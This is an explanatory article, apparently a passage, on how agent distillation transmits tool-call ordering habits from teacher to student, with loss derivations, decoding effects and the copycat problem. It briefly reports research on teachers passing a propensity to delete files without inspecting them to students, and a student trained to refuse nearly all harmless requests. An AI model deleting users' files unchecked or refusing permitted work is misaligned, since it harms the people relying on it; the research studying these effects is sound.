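# How the order of tool calls in training demonstrations becomes a habit of the trained agent

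## Agent demonstrations and the orders they contain

An AI agent is a language model that works on a task by issuing commands, known as tool calls, to other software. A tool call might search a database, edit a file or run a program. Developers often train one agent on recordings of another agent at work. The new agent learns the skill, and it may also learn the order in which the first agent did things. For example, whether it habitually looks at a file before deleting it may depend on whether the first agent consistently did so in the recordings.

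Researchers have only recently begun to test whether tool-using agents inherit habits from their training demonstrations. Most experiments record which action an agent picks first, and fewer record how it orders a fixed set of actions.

### One run, call by call

Suppose a user tells an agent that the disk holding a folder of reports is nearly full, and asks it to free some space. The agent has tools for listing a folder, looking up a file's details, making a folder, moving a file and deleting one. A run might go like this:

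1. `list_files("/srv/reports")` returns three names: `summary.csv`, `export_a.tmp` and `export_b.tmp`.
2. `stat_file("export_a.tmp")` returns a size of 9 GB and a last-opened date eight months ago.
3. `stat_file("export_b.tmp")` returns 11 GB, last opened yesterday.
4. `make_folder("/backup/exports")` creates a folder on a second disk.
5. `move_file("export_b.tmp", "/backup/exports")` succeeds.
6. `delete_file("export_a.tmp")` succeeds.
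7. The agent reports that it has freed 20 GB.

The model itself only produces text. A surrounding program, the scaffold, tells it which tools exist, runs each call and adds the result to the text that the model reads before it writes the next call. The full record of the run (the task, the agent's text, its tool calls and the results) is a trajectory. Kang, Jeong and colleagues (2025), in *Distilling LLM Agent into Small Models with Retrieval and Code Tools*, write it as a repeated cycle:

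$$\tau = \big((r_1, a_1, o_1), \dots, (r_L, a_L, o_L)\big)$$

Here $r$ is a thought, $a$ an action and $o$ an observation. Before step 4, the agent might have written the thought that the second export is still in use and that it will move the file. The words "last opened yesterday" are an observation from the file system.

### Why small agents learn from large ones

The model that produces the demonstrations is the teacher, and the model that learns from them is the student. The teacher is usually larger. The AI company Thinking Machines, in *On-Policy Distillation*, gives practical reasons for wanting a small model: it can run locally where privacy or security requires it, it is easier to keep updating, and it costs less to run. Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *A Comprehensive Survey of Agent Distillation across Models, Artifacts, and Harnesses*, give another reason to train a student.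 A company may keep its model's parameters secret, but customers still see how the model behaves, and a developer can train an open model on that behavior.

Training on agent demonstrations works well enough that the practice is unlikely to go away. Kang and colleagues used a teacher with 32 billion parameters and students with 0.5 to 7 billion, on factual and mathematical questions. Before training, most of the students could not act as agents when prompted to, and their code was often wrong or would not parse. After training, the smallest student matched a model three times its size that had learned only from written-out reasoning.

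In a larger and more recent case, Yuan, Zhao and colleagues (2026, *Davinci-Tool*) trained a 30-billion-parameter student on 30,395 trajectories generated with DeepSeek-V4-Pro. The student's score on τ²-bench, a test of conversational agents in retail and telecom settings, rose from 52.4 to 85.1. A 480-billion-parameter model from the same family scored 58.5. The trajectories average 6.26 tool calls each. A run of six calls contains fifteen pairs in which one call precedes another, and nobody chose most of those orderings on purpose.

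### Three training methods

The simplest way to train on a trajectory is behavioral cloning. At each point where the demonstrator acted, the trainer shows the student everything that came before and adjusts the student to make the demonstrator's action more probable. The demonstrator can be a person, a hand-written program or another model. For a language model, each action is a single token, which is a word or part of a word, so one tool call consists of many predictions.

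Sequence-level distillation comes from machine translation. Earlier distillation gave the student the teacher's probability for every possible next word. In *Sequence-Level Knowledge Distillation*, Kim and Rush (2016) proposed a method that needs only finished sentences. They trained a teacher, had it translate the training set, and then trained the student on those translations as if they were the correct answers. They produced the translations by beam search, which keeps a few promising partial sentences and returns the best-scoring complete one, and noted that one could sample from the teacher instead. With agents, the finished sentence becomes a finished trajectory, and the method amounts to behavioral cloning with a model as the demonstrator.

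The student in this setup does not receive the teacher's probabilities, so much of the information in them is lost. Kim and Rush found that, for German and English, the single decoded sentence held on average 1.3% of the teacher's probability. The rest was on translations that the student was not trained on. A recorded trajectory is likewise one of many possible outcomes. Perhaps the teacher would look up `export_b.tmp` first in half of all cleanup runs, but one recording cannot show this.

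In on-policy distillation, the student attempts the task itself, and the teacher scores each token the student wrote. Thinking Machines compares ordinary distillation to watching a chess grandmaster, whose games rarely reach the positions a novice gets into, and on-policy distillation to having a teacher grade each of one's own moves. In the company's version, the penalty for a token is the student's log-probability minus the teacher's. If the student opens the cleanup task with a deletion, and gives the first token of that call a probability of 0.4 where the teacher would give it 0.05, the penalty is $\log(0.4/0.05)$, or about 2.1. The student can still learn the teacher's ordering preferences this way, but it learns them from scores on situations its own actions produced.

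In *A Survey of On-Policy Distillation for Large Language Models*, Song and Zheng (2026) distinguish training methods by who produced the earlier steps. The student learns what to do next after someone else's steps in behavioral cloning and sequence-level distillation, and after its own in on-policy distillation.

### The loss on a recorded trajectory

Training on recorded trajectories usually minimizes a quantity of this form:

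$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = -\sum_i m_i \,\log p_\theta(y_i \mid y_{<i})$$

The $y_i$ are the tokens of the trajectory in sequence, $y_{<i}$ is everything before token $i$ (including the task), and $p_\theta$ is the student's probability for the token that came next. The mask $m_i$ is 1 for tokens the agent wrote and 0 for all others. Kang and colleagues leave observations out of the loss this way, as do Yuan and colleagues. Luo and colleagues give a more general version with an optional weight on each decision, so a developer can make some steps count more than others.

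In the cleanup run, the loss includes the tokens of `stat_file("export_a.tmp")` but not the result (9 GB, eight months old), because there is little point in training the student to predict what a file system will return. The result is still part of the context $y_{<i}$ when the student learns to produce the deletion in step 6. The student can therefore learn to delete files that nobody has opened for months. It can also learn a cruder rule, that a deletion comes after a couple of lookups, whatever they return. Both rules fit this one run equally well, so the loss does not distinguish between them.

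### Forced order and free order

Some of the order in the cleanup run was unavoidable. The agent needed the name `export_a.tmp` to delete the file, and that name came from step 1. *ParaAgent* (Yue, Wang and colleagues, 2026) used language models to sort pairs of tools by how they depend on each other. It counts this case as a value dependency, which means the later call needs an argument that only the earlier call's output can supply. In one example, the first tool lists cocktails and the second returns the recipe for a given drink's ID.

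Step 5 has a different kind of dependency on step 4, a state dependency. `move_file` takes no value from `make_folder`, since the agent made up the folder's name, but the move fails if the folder does not exist. Yue and colleagues illustrate this with a tool that can add a table to a document only after another tool has created the document. Either kind of dependency forces the order of the steps.

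Steps 2 and 3 are not tied in this way. The agent could look up the second export before the first without changing anything that follows. An order is free when reversing it doesn't change whether the task succeeds. Yue and colleagues give the example of two weather tools, one for current conditions and one for a 16-day forecast, which both take coordinates that the user has already given.

Whether one tool has to run before another can depend on what the user provides. A tool that converts an address to coordinates has to run before a search for nearby places if the user gave only an address, but the search can run without it if the user gave the coordinates.

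Whether an agent needs to look up a file before deleting it also depends on how success is measured, even when the tools stay the same. `delete_file` accepts any name from the list in step 1, whether or not the agent has looked the file up. A checker that measures only free disk space would pass a run that deleted both exports without looking them up. A checker that also required recently used files to survive would fail that run, and an agent that never looked files up could pass only by luck.

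Developers mostly filter trajectories by outcome. Kang and colleagues sampled one trajectory per question and discarded those that reached a wrong answer. Yuan and colleagues ran programs that checked for the requested result and, for tasks that required a particular sequence, checked the order too. Filters like these should catch most violations of a required order, because the run usually fails. When a task allows several orders, the filters accept whichever one the teacher happened to use. The data doesn't label which orders were required. As Luo and colleagues point out, two tools may always appear in the same order because the second uses the first one's output, or because the teacher happened to schedule them that way.

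### Arranging, choosing and leaving out

An ordering habit is a tendency to make certain calls before others, or to skip a preparatory call, when the task allows either choice. The definition covers three behaviors that are easy to confuse.

In the narrowest sense, order is how a fixed set of calls is arranged, as when an agent nearly always looks up files in alphabetical order. The natural measure is precedence share, the fraction of trajectories containing both call A and call B in which A comes first.

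Agents can also differ in which kind of action they take first. Faced with the full disk, one agent starts by moving files and another by deleting them. The first-action rate is the share of tasks on which an agent's first scored action belongs to a given class. It measures choice rather than order, since an agent that deletes one file and stops has a first action but no sequence of actions.

A precedence share also can't detect when the agent skips a call. Looking up a file after deleting it makes no sense, so the realistic alternative to "look, then delete" is to delete without looking. If 100 runs all end in a deletion and only 30 include a lookup beforehand, the precedence share for looking first is still 100%, because it counts only the runs that contain both calls. It leaves out the 70 runs in which the agent deleted without looking.

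*Subliminal Transfer of Unsafe Behaviors in AI Agent Distillation* (Dang, Xie and Younis, 2026) reports experiments with deletion-prone teachers that score an agent's first "substantive" action and ignore preparatory ones such as listing a directory. An agent that studied a file's details before deleting it would receive the same score as one that deleted it at once. This is a sensible way to measure a preference for deletion, but it does not show whether the student has stopped checking files before deleting them.

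### The permission commands

Dang and colleagues ran a second set of experiments on shell commands, the typed instructions that control a Unix-like computer. On such systems a file has an owner, a group, and separate permissions for the owner, for members of the group and for everyone else, as GNU's manual chapter *Changing file attributes* sets out. Three of the commands recur in the experiments:

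- `chmod` changes the permissions. `chmod 600 key` lets the owner read and write the file `key` and shuts everyone else out. `chmod 777 key` lets anyone at all read, write and execute it.
- `chown` changes who owns the file, and can change its group as well. The permissions may stay as they were, but they now apply to different people.
- `setfacl` edits an access control list, which can make exceptions for named users. The manual page *SETFACL(1)* gives the example `setfacl -m u:lisa:r file`, which lets one additional user, lisa, read the file.

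Dang and colleagues overstate the similarity between `chmod` and its alternatives when they call them semantically equivalent. The commands do different things, and `chown` is the right fix for a file with the wrong owner. They are comparable here because the test tasks are vague. The agent is typically told only that a configuration file has incorrect access settings, which any of the three commands might fix. If it nearly always tries `chmod` first, that preference doesn't come from the task.

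### What "disposition" means

A disposition, for an agent, is a stable probability of acting one way across tasks that leave the matter open. Dang and colleagues define their version, deletion propensity, as an average:

$$P_{\text{del}}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{t \sim \mathcal{T}_{\text{ambig}}}\big[\pi_\theta(\mathcal{A}_{\text{delete}} \mid t)\big]$$

$\mathcal{T}_{\text{ambig}}$ is a set of tasks on which deleting something and doing something milder are both valid, and $\pi_\theta(\mathcal{A}_{\text{delete}} \mid t)$ is the total probability that agent $\theta$ gives to the destructive actions on task $t$. In practice, this probability is estimated by running the agent many times and counting how often it takes a destructive action. One can define a disposition to look before deleting in the same way, by counting lookups on tasks that would succeed without them. Neither measure involves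 a claim about motives, since an agent can have a high probability of deleting without wanting to delete anything or having any view about `chmod`.

An average is not enough to show that a propensity is stable. An agent with a deletion propensity of 30% could delete first about 30% of the time on every kind of task, or it could always delete first when the task concerns log files, which make up 30% of the test, and never otherwise. The second agent's habit is specific to log files, so using the average to predict what it would do with a user's account would give the wrong answer.

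## How the training loss turns a demonstrated order into a probability

An agent trained on demonstrations tends to repeat the demonstrator's habits about as often as they appear in the demonstrations.

Suppose a developer has 1,000 recordings of an agent cleaning up a disk. In each one, the agent has just listed the same folder and found the same old export. In 700 recordings it next looks up the file's details and then deletes it, and in the other 300 it deletes the file immediately. Every run frees the space, so the lookup is optional. These recordings differ in whether the agent makes a preparatory call, but the algebra is the same when they differ only in the order of the calls.

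### From whole runs to single steps

Luo and colleagues keep the agent's choices and the environment's responses apart in their notation, and the probability of a run $\tau$ follows from it:

$$P(\tau) = \prod_t \pi_\theta(a_t \mid h_t)\; T(e_{t+1}, o_{t+1} \mid e_t, a_t)$$

Here $h_t$ is the task plus the visible history, $e_t$ is the state of the environment (which the agent may see only in part), and $T$ is the rule for how the environment responds. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum, and the $T$ terms contain no $\theta$, because training an agent can't change how a file system behaves. So developers can mask tool results out of the loss, as Zhong, Zheng and colleagues do in *SOD* (2026) for small tool-using agents, without losing anything relevant to the agent's choices.

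Each action splits into tokens in the same way. Kim and Rush point out that a translation model's loss on a whole sentence is exactly the sum of its losses on the words, and the same holds for a trajectory. The loss therefore has no separate term for order. The probability of an order is just the product of the next-step probabilities along it. In the cleanup data, "look up, then delete" comes to

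$$\frac{700}{1000} \times \frac{700}{700} = 0.7$$

since the agent looked the file up in 700 of the 1,000 runs and went on to delete it in all 700.

Only the first factor reflects a real choice. If the agent writes its calls without comment, both routes begin with the same tool-call marker and first differ at the function name, `stat_file` or `delete_file`. If the agent writes a thought first, the routes differ earlier, perhaps at the word "check", and the thought almost determines the function name.

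### Why the loss is lowest at 70/30

Let $p$ be the student's probability of looking the file up. The part of the loss that depends on this choice is

$$\mathcal{L}(p) = -700 \ln p - 300 \ln (1-p)$$

Setting the derivative to zero gives $700/p = 300/(1-p)$, so $p = 0.7$. Moving away from 0.7 in either direction raises the loss:

| Student's probability of looking first | Average loss per recording |
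|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.693 |
| 0.70 | 0.611 |
| 0.90 | 0.765 |
| 0.99 | 1.389 |

A student that always looked first would have a very high loss, because it would give each of the 300 immediate deletions a probability near zero. The loss can't fall below 0.611, the entropy, or unpredictability, of a 70/30 choice.

*Which Tokens, in What Order, and How Fast?* (Strauss, Fowl and Razin, 2026) derives the gradients of several distillation losses. For the loss that corresponds to supervised training, the push on a token's score is the teacher's probability for that token minus the student's. If the teacher looks first 70% of the time, a student that does so 50% of the time gets a push of 0.2 toward looking first, and a student that does so 90% of the time gets an equal push away from it. The push is zero only when the two probabilities match. Behavioral cloning uses recorded choices instead of the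 teacher's probabilities, but the push averaged over the 1,000 recordings is the same.

This calculation does not depend on why the demonstrator acted in a certain order. If an agent must make a folder before it moves a file there, all 1,000 successful runs contain that order, and the ideal student learns it with probability 1. The same happens when an order is optional but the demonstrator always follows it, such as looking up files alphabetically, because the counts are the same.

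The student learns how often the teacher took each action after a given history, which can differ from how often the teacher took it overall. Suppose the teacher always looks up exports before deleting them and always deletes temporary files without looking them up, and the 1,000 tasks include 700 exports and 300 temporary files. If the student can tell the two apart, it will learn this rule and bring this part of the loss to zero. Otherwise, it will minimize the loss by looking up files of either kind first 70% of the time, so it will sometimes delete an export without looking it up, which the teacher never did.

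Zucchet and Linderman (2026), in *Divergence controls entropy in distillation*, prove a general version of this. Once supervised training has converged, the student's average entropy equals its average loss on the training data, so it exceeds the teacher's entropy by exactly the student's divergence from the teacher. In the example, the teacher's entropy is 0, and the confused student's entropy and loss are both 0.611. Zucchet and Linderman checked the identity on the OLMo 2 models, whose training data are public, and it held closely after both pretraining and fine-tuning. A student that can't match its teacher should therefore be more random than the teacher, on average.

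There is also direct evidence that fine-tuning can teach a model a set of frequencies. *Probabilistic Calibration Is a Trainable Capability in Language Models* (2026) trained 12 models to sample from mathematical distributions. One of its two methods used only sampled completions, much as behavioral cloning uses only sampled actions. The models came substantially closer to the intended distributions, including families of distributions not seen in training. The prompts explicitly requested a random draw, so the result supports the mechanism but doesn't show that an agent's tool calls follow it.

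### Decoding can turn a preference into a rule

A student that has learned 70/30 need not act 70/30. Developers often run models at a temperature below 1, which favors likely tokens. With temperature $T$, the probability of each token becomes

$$\tilde p(a) = \frac{p(a)^{1/T}}{\sum_b p(b)^{1/T}}$$

Sampling at $T = 0.5$ squares the token probabilities and rescales them to sum to 1. If one token determines the choice, the probability of looking first rises from 0.7 to $0.49/(0.49+0.09)$, or about 0.84. Greedy decoding, which always takes the most likely token, raises it to 1.

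Another common setting, top-p sampling, keeps the most likely tokens until their combined probability reaches a threshold, and discards the rest. Zhong and colleagues evaluated their agents at temperature 1 with a threshold of 0.6. The lookup's 70% already passes that threshold, so a 70/30 student would never delete without looking up first. An evaluator could conclude that the student had learned to check first, even though it still assigns a 30% probability to skipping the check.

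Sharpening can also favor the less likely order. Suppose the student can start an inspection with any of three first tokens, which have probabilities of 25%, 25% and 20%, while immediate deletion has a single first token at 30%. Greedy decoding then always deletes immediately, although inspection has a total probability of 70%. At temperature 0.5, the share of inspections falls to about 65%.

The effect compounds when the developer also samples the teacher at a low temperature. If a teacher looks first 70% of the time at temperature 1, sampling it at 0.5 raises that to about 84%. A student that learns this new split and is also sampled at 0.5 looks first about 97% of the time.

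### What a success filter changes

*Step Rejection Fine-Tuning* (2026) describes the standard way to filter agent recordings by success, which is to generate several trajectories per task and fine-tune on the ones that solve it. *Success Conditioning as Policy Improvement* (2026) analyzes this kind of imitation as a way to improve an agent without estimating the value of any single action.

If an order $a$ has frequency $q(a)$ among all attempts and succeeds at a rate $s(a)$, its frequency after filtering is

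$$q'(a) = \frac{q(a)\,s(a)}{\sum_b q(b)\,s(b)}$$

When both orders always succeed, the success rates cancel, so the split stays at 70/30 however many rounds of filtering and retraining the developer runs.

Suppose that deleting at once fails a fifth of the time, perhaps because the agent sometimes deletes a file still in use and the checker detects this. Of 1,000 attempts, all 700 inspected runs and 240 of the 300 immediate deletions pass the check. The split moves only from 70/30 to about 74/26, even though most users would find that failure rate alarming. To reach 90/10 in one round, deleting at once would have to fail about three quarters of the time. If each new student supplies the next round's recordings, three rounds at the original failure rate would bring the split to about 82/18.

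A filter with another criterion can shift the order much more. If a developer samples two successful runs per task and keeps the shorter one, the kept run includes an inspection only when both runs did, which happens $0.7 \times 0.7 = 49\%$ of the time. Inspection drops from 70% of runs to 49% after one round of filtering because it takes an extra call. *Step Rejection Fine-Tuning* adds a language model that marks which individual steps are worth training on. Such a model could also shift a free order toward whatever it rates as good practice.

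### When the recordings contain only one order

A minority order can disappear before training starts if the student is trained only on the teacher's best-scoring output, as in Kim and Rush's practice. If the cleanup teacher had one wording for each route, this method would produce 1,000 recordings in which the agent looks first and none in which it deletes at once. An ideal student of those recordings would look first 100% of the time, and raising its temperature would not restore the teacher's split.

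Kim and Rush measured how much probability their student models gave to their own greedily decoded translations. For English to German, the average was 0.9% for an ordinary student and 16.9% for one trained on the teacher's decoded outputs. They suspected that this concentration of probability was why the method worked, since the student no longer used parameters to model the teacher's less likely translations. That helps when any good translation will do, but it removes the teacher's variety along with its mistakes. The agent recipes that sample their trajectories keep more of that variety.

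Suppose a travel agent has to check the weather, the exchange rate and the train times, and no call depends on another's result. There are $3! = 6$ valid orders. If the teacher always checks the weather first, then the exchange rate, then the trains, the recordings omit the other five orders. With four independent calls, a single fixed order would omit 23 of 24.

The recordings contain only three histories at which the student must choose a call: no calls yet, weather done, and weather plus exchange rate done. The student learns which call comes next after each. No recording covers the case where the train times came back first, so the student's behavior there depends on how it generalizes. The precedence share for each of the three pairs is 100%, as it would be if each call needed the previous one's output. Recordings of other orders, whether the teacher's own or made by shuffling independent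 calls, would show that this order isn't required.

In practice, orders missing from the recordings keep a little probability, so they can still turn up occasionally in a student's runs. The push that lowers an option absent from the recordings equals the student's current probability for that option, so the push weakens as the option becomes rare. Zucchet and Linderman likewise conclude that pretrained models tend to give some probability to continuations outside their data.

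### Forward and reverse KL with a two-order teacher

On-policy distillation usually minimizes a different quantity from behavioral cloning. Both are forms of the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far one distribution is from another. With $q$ for the teacher and $p$ for the student:

$$\text{forward KL} = \sum_a q(a)\ln\frac{q(a)}{p(a)}, \qquad \text{reverse KL} = \sum_a p(a)\ln\frac{p(a)}{q(a)}$$

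*Entropy-Aware On-Policy Distillation of Language Models* (2026) explains that minimizing forward KL divergence on samples from the teacher is ordinary supervised learning. Forward KL heavily penalizes a student that assigns very low probability to something the teacher does. Reverse KL penalizes a student for doing what the teacher rarely does, but adds little penalty for leaving out some of the teacher's behavior.

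A student trained with reverse KL can match a 70/30 teacher instead of collapsing to 100/0, even though researchers often describe reverse KL as "mode-seeking". Forward and reverse KL are both zero only when the student is also at 70/30. Zucchet and Linderman show that the two give nearly the same gradients once the student is close to the teacher. The choice between them matters when the student can't match the teacher or starts far from it.

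Suppose a student must always use the same order. *CoDMD* (2026), a paper on video generation, shows that the reverse KL of committing to one option is exactly $-\ln$ of that option's weight. This is $-\ln 0.7 \approx 0.36$ for always looking first and $-\ln 0.3 \approx 1.20$ for always deleting at once, so the student should commit to the majority order. The forward KL is infinite either way, because the student gives zero probability to an order the teacher sometimes uses.

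Real students are less limited than this, but they show the same tendency. Zucchet and Linderman distilled larger Qwen3 models into one with 0.6 billion parameters, using forward and reverse KL on both student-written and teacher-written text. Forward KL raised the student's entropy and reverse KL lowered it in every combination. Training on student-written text raised entropy slightly, but this effect was two to three times smaller than that of the divergence. So if on-policy distillation makes an ordering preference more rigid, the likely cause is reverse KL, the divergence it usually uses, rather than training on the student's own runs.

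A bad starting point matters more. Suppose the student begins by looking first 99.9% of the time, and the teacher deletes at once in 30% of runs. By Strauss and colleagues' formulas, forward KL pushes the score for deletion up by about 0.3. Reverse KL pushes it up by only about 0.006, about 50 times less, because its push is multiplied by the student's own probability of deleting, 0.001. Strauss and colleagues saw the same pattern in a coding experiment, in which a student had to learn software functions released after its own training. Where the student initially gave the first token of the right function name a probability of at most 0.001, forward KL quickly brought that probability to the teacher's rate of naming the function, and reverse KL was far slower.

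*UOPD* (2026) combines reverse and forward KL to train agents. It applies reverse KL to the student's own actions when it keeps them, and supervised training, which amounts to forward KL, to the teacher's corrections. These corrections could teach the student an order of tool calls that it would almost never produce on its own.

All of this assumes a comparison at each token. One can also apply reverse KL to complete outputs, and then the student's later mistakes affect how it learns to begin. Strauss and colleagues show that the student is in effect learning from an altered teacher,

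$$\bar q(a) \propto q(a)\, e^{-D(a)}$$

where $D(a)$ is the reverse KL between student and teacher over everything that follows $a$. Suppose that $D$ is 2 after a lookup, since the student still has to interpret the result and decide, and 0.2 after an immediate deletion, since there is little left to do. The altered teacher then looks first only 28% of the time, though the real one does so 70% of the time.

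Strauss and colleagues found a case of this in chatbots. Their teacher refused 17.5% of a set of harmless requests, and a student trained on complete outputs came to refuse nearly all of them. They attribute this to refusals being short and formulaic, which leaves less room for the student to differ from the teacher. By the same reasoning, this kind of training could favor skipping a preparatory call, although the experiment involved no tools. The distortion should fade once the student also matches the teacher on what follows, but they prove that in a simple navigation task recovery can take exponentially many updates.

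Most developers use the token-level version. *Revisiting On-Policy Distillation* (Fu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) explains that this version is less noisy. In the worst case, the variance of the training signal grows with the fourth power of the output's length for complete outputs, but with the square for single tokens. The token-level version still has a weakness on long runs, because the teacher must score text it would not have written. Fu and colleagues show a student stuck in a loop while the teacher still gives the repeated words a high probability. Zhong and colleagues found that wrong tool calls make student and teacher diverge faster at later steps. The student should therefore learn the teacher's preference about the first call more reliably than those about the fifth or sixth.

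### A few tokens can steer the whole response

If the choice between looking and deleting depends on one function name, it contributes very little to the total loss. Moving a student from 90/10 to the correct 70/30 lowers the loss by 0.15 per recording. In a trajectory where the agent wrote 500 tokens, that is 0.0003 per token, too small to notice on a loss curve.

In a related case, Shen, Chen and Mao (2026, *Behavior Leverage Imbalance in Multi-Teacher On-Policy Distillation*) trained a 9-billion-parameter student with two teachers made from the same base model. One teacher specialized in tool calls and the other in direct answers, and each scored the student on its own kind of example. They tested the student on 4,000 decision points from simulated conversations, half needing a tool call and half a direct answer.

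The student made 91.5% of the required tool calls, up from 68.5% for the base model. But it also called a tool in 14.2% of the cases that needed a direct answer, up from 7.2%. (The paper's first version gave 13.7%; the later figure averages three training runs.) The tool-call teacher's examples contained fewer tokens than the other teacher's, and the average disagreement per token was smaller too, so the tool-call teacher hadn't simply outweighed the other one.

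Shen and colleagues argue that position matters more than quantity. The marker that opens a tool call and the function name after it commit the model to a course of action, while a correction in the middle of an answer may change only a phrase. When they capped the loss on tokens where student and teacher disagreed unusually strongly, unnecessary calls fell to 9.0%, but required calls also fell, to 86.5%.

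In the revised paper, Shen and colleagues identify a more specific cause of the unnecessary calls. To save computation, they trained the student on only each teacher's 32 most likely tokens at each position. The answering teacher's 32 tokens held 99.99% of its probability but usually left out the tool-call marker. The tool-call teacher could therefore raise the marker's probability, but the answering teacher could not directly lower it. When Shen and colleagues added the marker at every position in the answers, unnecessary calls dropped to 3.7%. Adding a different token with a similar teacher probability left them at about 13%, which is good evidence that the missing marker was part of the cause. However, adding the marker also reduced required calls by 12.4 percentage points, which is too large a loss to recommend it as a fix.

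This experiment measured whether the model called a tool at all, not the order of its calls. But the frequency-matching argument assumes that the loss covers every option, and here it failed when a shortcut discarded only a ten-thousandth of the teacher's probability. A student that already has a habit of deleting immediately might keep it for the same reason, if its teacher does so too rarely for the loss to include that option.

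### What the derivation leaves open

The algebra describes a student that has reached the lowest possible loss on plentiful data, but real recordings are limited. Ten recordings from a 70/30 teacher have about a 15% chance of showing a lookup in half the runs or fewer. An order that the teacher uses 1% of the time has about a 37% chance of not appearing in 100 recordings. Many datasets also have just one recording per task, so the observed frequency for any exact history is either 0 or 1, and the student can learn a 70/30 split only if it treats similar tasks alike. *Learning to Answer from Correct Demonstrations* (2025) argues more broadly that matching a demonstrator's distribution may be impossible with the available data and model, and that giving a correct answer is an easier goal and usually the one that matters. That goal is enough for someone who cares only about success, but it doesn't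 determine which of two working orders the student will use.

The student also starts with its own habits. *Do Language Models Mix?* (2026) tested models that were told to choose between actions with stated probabilities. One model, Nemotron, picked an action 56% of the time when the stated probability was 1%. Reasoning before answering made the models' choices more deterministic. *Sample What You Say* (2026) describes earlier work which found that instruction-tuned models tend to settle on one answer when asked for a random draw, and that each stage of training after pretraining makes this tendency worse. These models were following a prompt and had not trained on the target frequencies, so the results don't contradict the derivation. But they suggest that a short training run may stop well before the student reaches 70/30, leaving it skewed toward its old preference.

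The student's behavior on new tasks is harder to predict because the loss constrains it only at histories like those in the recordings. If the cleanup student is asked to delete old database records, it might carry over its 70/30 split or fall back on whatever the base model did. The outcome depends largely on whether the student learned to base the deletion on what the lookup returned or only on the lookup having happened.

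## When earlier calls drive the next call

A student can't learn from a single cleanup run whether deleting a file should depend on what the lookup returned or only on a lookup having come just before. Even a thousand runs won't settle this if the lookups always return the same kind of result.

### A lookup whose result never mattered

Suppose all 1,000 recordings of a cleanup agent follow the sequence list, inspect, delete. The tasks all involved abandoned exports, so every inspection returned a last-opened date many months in the past. A model trained on these recordings could learn to delete a file if nobody has opened it for months, or it could learn to call `delete_file` after `stat_file` whatever the date.

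Both students give the deletion a probability of 1 after every inspection result in the recordings, so both have zero loss on this choice. They differ only on inspection results that never occurred in the recordings. A million more recordings of abandoned exports would not reveal this difference, and neither would a validation set drawn from the same tasks. Their precedence shares and first-action rates are also identical.

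To distinguish a student that reads the date from one that ignores it, the developer can add a recording with a similar folder and file name in which the inspection returns "last opened yesterday" and the teacher moves the file instead of deleting it. A student that reads the date can still reach zero loss. With one such recording, a student that ignores the date does best by deleting with probability 1000/1001, for a total loss of about 7.9. With 100 such recordings, its total loss is at least 335.

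One exception among 1,001 recordings is a weak signal, and a large model could memorize it. The exceptions also have to vary, because if every file the teacher kept were a `.csv`, a student could learn to go by the extension and still ignore the date. Recordings in which the teacher deletes an old export without inspecting it wouldn't help either, because they show that the inspection is optional but not whether its result matters.

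### The copycat problem

Researchers in driving and robotics encountered this problem before tool-using language models were common. *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (Wen, Lin and colleagues, 2020) describes a car at a red light. The expert driver brakes at every time step until the light turns green, then presses the throttle at every step. A policy that repeats the expert's previous action predicts every action correctly except the first press of the throttle. If the policy drives the car itself, it never leaves the light, because its previous action was always to brake.

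Wen and colleagues expected this "copycat problem" wherever an expert's successive actions are strongly correlated and the policy can infer past actions from its input. A driving policy can do this by comparing two video frames, while a language-model agent usually has its earlier calls word for word in its context.

To measure the problem, they trained clones on six simulated robot tasks. Each clone saw the robot's joint positions at the current and previous time steps, but not its velocity. They then trained a separate small network to predict a policy's next action from its nine previous actions alone. A clone that had learned to copy its previous actions should be easier to predict this way than the expert, and the clones were easier to predict on all six tasks. For Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, the network's mean squared error was 0.0086 for the expert and 0.0011 for the clone.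 Clones also tended to earn less reward, relative to the expert, on tasks where this gap was larger. One walking robot kept its right knee extended and fell over, and some simulated cheetahs never started to move.

This measure detects fixed sequences as well as literal repetition, since an agent that always calls B after A is also predictable from its past actions. The comparison with the expert is essential because the expert is also predictable when the task forces a certain order.

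To fix this, Wen and colleagues split the policy into an encoder, which compresses the input, and a decoder, which chooses the action. They trained a third network, the adversary, to predict the previous action from the compressed input, and trained the encoder to make those predictions fail. Removing everything about the previous action would have discarded useful information, because the correct next action often resembles it. They therefore gave the adversary the correct next action as well, so the encoder had to remove only the information about the previous action that the next one didn't already provide. They also penalized the encoder for passing on more information than necessary.

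The full method raised the average reward on Hopper from 293 to 1,086, where the expert earned 1,780. It helped much less on a simulated humanoid, raising the reward from 565 to 671, where the expert earned 4,963. On Hopper, a version with the adversary but no information penalty had about ten times the ordinary clone's error in predicting the expert's actions, yet it earned more than twice the reward. This result is especially relevant to anyone who selects models by validation loss.

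Chuang, Yang and colleagues (2022), in *Resolving Copycat Problems in Visual Imitation Learning via Residual Action Prediction*, also stress that copycat policies have low loss on both training and validation data, so the problem is not overfitting. They trained part of the network to predict how the expert's action changes from one step to the next, which rewards it for noticing whatever made the expert change. This worked on camera images, where the earlier method had helped little. It has no direct equivalent for tool calls, because calls such as `stat_file` and `delete_file` can't be subtracted from each other the way steering angles can.

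### Causal confusion

The copycat problem is a form of causal confusion, in which an imitator mistakes something that correlates with the expert's action for its cause. The green light causes the driver to press the throttle, while the previous action only correlates with the next one. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (2019) identified the general problem. The survey *Causal Machine Learning* (2022) describes a learner that sees everything the expert saw but does not know which parts the expert acted on. The proposed remedy was to train policies for many possible sets of causes, then intervene in the environment to find the right set. The original tests used only simplified settings.

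The problem also occurs without copying of past actions. *Decoding Task Progress from VLA Representations* (2026) tested a robot policy trained to put a named fruit on a plate. When the researchers changed the instruction to name another fruit in the scene, the robot reached for the original fruit in all 10 trials. When they swapped the positions of the named fruit and another object, it grasped the named fruit in only 3 of 18 trials. *Spurious Tool Use* (2026) reports a related failure in which language-model agents trained by reinforcement learning came to associate certain tools with irrelevant cues.

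Keeping the history fixed while changing the correct action can expose the confusion. *Exposing the Copycat Problem of Imitation-based Planner* (Zhou, Shi and Li, 2025) does this for driving software, using a benchmark that pairs the same second of recorded driving with several destinations, such as one to the left and one straight ahead. A planner that only extrapolates from its recent motion cannot reach them all. The recording with the recently opened file applies the same idea to training data.

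No general fix exists. *Deploying Embodied Model with Online Residual Imitation* (2026) notes that each known case has needed either its own fix or expensive queries asking the expert what to do during the learner's runs. It also mentions earlier work that attributed the failures to a shift in the situations the learner meets rather than to causal confusion.

### Compounding error

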